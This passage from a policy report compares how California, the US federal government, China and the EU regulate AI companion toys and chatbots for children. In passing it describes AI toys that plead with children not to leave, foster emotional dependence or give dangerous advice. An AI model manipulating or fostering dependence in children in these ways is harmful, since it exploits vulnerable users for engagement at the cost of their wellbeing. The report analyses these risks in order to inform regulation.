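OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, argues that the bill protects teenagers while letting them keep using AI to learn. She defends memory in particular, saying it helps a chatbot apply safeguards consistently and detect worrying patterns. OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that keep teenagers as users. Her argument also concerns users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use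 its models, yet three of the four toys that PIRG tested in 2025 relied on some version of ChatGPT, according to the Assembly committee.

The year before, the California Legislature passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexually explicit exchanges with them. Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could end up keeping minors from using conversational AI at all. He has now accepted that outcome for toys, but not for chatbots on phones.

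### Washington has mostly asked questions

The federal law most relevant to talking toys is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and it applies to toys that send a child's voice to a server. It covers what happens to the recording, so a toy that begs a child not to leave could still comply.

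In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. None of the seven was a toy maker, and such orders gather information but don't set rules. The following month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. At the end of August 2026, O'Leary still wrote of "the absence of federal action".

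### China's rules on emotional dependence

China regulates the relationship more directly. Five government departments jointly issued rules on humanlike AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not induce emotional dependence, pander to users excessively or damage users' real relationships, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

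The rules are strictest for children. Providers may not offer minors a virtual family member or romantic partner. A child under 14 needs a guardian's consent for any other service the rules cover. Minors must use a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to see summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

The law firm's narrower reading of the rules is more plausible than that of CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, which describes them as banning "virtual companions" for minors. Such a ban would seem to outlaw any toy sold as a friend. If the rules banned every companion, guardians of under-14s would have little left to consent to.

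China's rules don't name toys, but they cover audio services, so a toy bear that acts as a child's companion probably requires a parent's permission. A bear that teaches English may not, because the rules exclude education services. That gives toy makers a reason to describe a companion as a tutor. The rules also cover only services offered to the public in China, so they don't protect a child in Ohio who has a Chinese-made toy.

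Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Regulators can suspend a service, but the fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. California's maximum penalty is $15,000 for each affected child.

### Europe's toy law arrives in 2030

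Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in a way that distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's standard example is a voice-activated toy that encourages children to do something dangerous. A toy that makes a child reluctant to leave it would be a harder case, since a regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. The Act also requires makers to let people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, and it set August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

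The European Union's new toy safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025), covers all products intended for play by children under 14, including a soft toy for a three-year-old. It came into force on 1 January 2026 but will not fully apply to toys until 1 August 2030, according to PTAC, Latvia's consumer protection authority. A child who is three now will be six or seven by then.

Under the regulation, a manufacturer's safety assessment should cover, "where appropriate", the health risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health. This seems to be new for toy law, which has traditionally dealt with hazards such as choking, fire and poisonous paint. But the regulation sets no specific requirements for AI and leaves them to the AI Act. Under that Act, AI in a toy counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the toy needs an independent check. A chatbot that supplies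 a toy bear's conversation may not be a safety component, so the strictest duties may not apply to it. Internet-connected toys that talk or film do face a tougher cybersecurity check.

The regulation relies on the same enforcement for these toys as for others. According to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*, each toy will carry a digital passport that shoppers can open with a QR code and customs officers can use to check compliance. The passport will show that the maker has declared the toy compliant, but not how the toy responds to a sad child.

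In March 2026, the Cambridge team called for safety marks to help parents choose AI toys. Toys in Britain already carry a UKCA or CE mark, which means the maker declares that the toy meets safety rules. Those rules date from 2011 and mainly cover physical and chemical hazards, so a toy bear can carry the mark no matter how it responds when a child says she loves it.

### Duties that nobody has to meet

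California's Adam's Law and China's rules cover many of the duties that researchers have proposed for designers. They differ most on what happens when a child wants to stop using a companion or a company wants to stop offering it.

| Proposed duty | California, from July 2027 | China, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the child it is a machine | Yes, in language a child can understand, with repeats in long sessions | Yes |
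| Claim no feelings | Yes | Only a ban on emotional manipulation |
| Let the child leave | May not discourage breaks | Must stop promptly when asked |
| Give notice before closing the service | No | Yes, or a prompt announcement if that is impossible |
| Make room for make-believe and other children | No | No |
| Show long-term effects on children | No | No |

China's rule on closures would have applied to a shutdown like Moxie's, but the company could have complied by giving a few weeks' warning. The rule doesn't require a toy to keep working offline.

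Both governments require an assessment before launch, but neither requires makers to show that a companion benefits children or does them no lasting harm. California's assessment must summarise how the company evaluated possible harms and cite the research it consulted. A company may rely entirely on public benchmarks if it justifies doing so. These assessments can reveal that a toy gives dangerous advice on its first day, but not how two years with it will affect a child's friendships. They may also miss behaviour that gets worse over weeks, as it did in the simulations of children and companions.

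California also requires repeated checks after launch, with an independent audit by 2029 and another every two years. The auditors will check whether a company followed the law, not how its young users are developing. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. This probably exempts Curio, Miko and FoloToy, which make most of the talking toys that researchers have tested, but not a large company such as Mattel.

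In its guidance on AI and children, first issued in 2020 and revised since, UNICEF asks governments and companies to support children's development and wellbeing as well as protect their safety and privacy. The guidance is not legally binding.

Legislators could charge every maker a small fee per toy and use the money to pay independent researchers to follow the children. This would spare small companies the cost of long trials and keep companies from choosing who studies their products, but parents would still be buying the toys for years before the first results came in.
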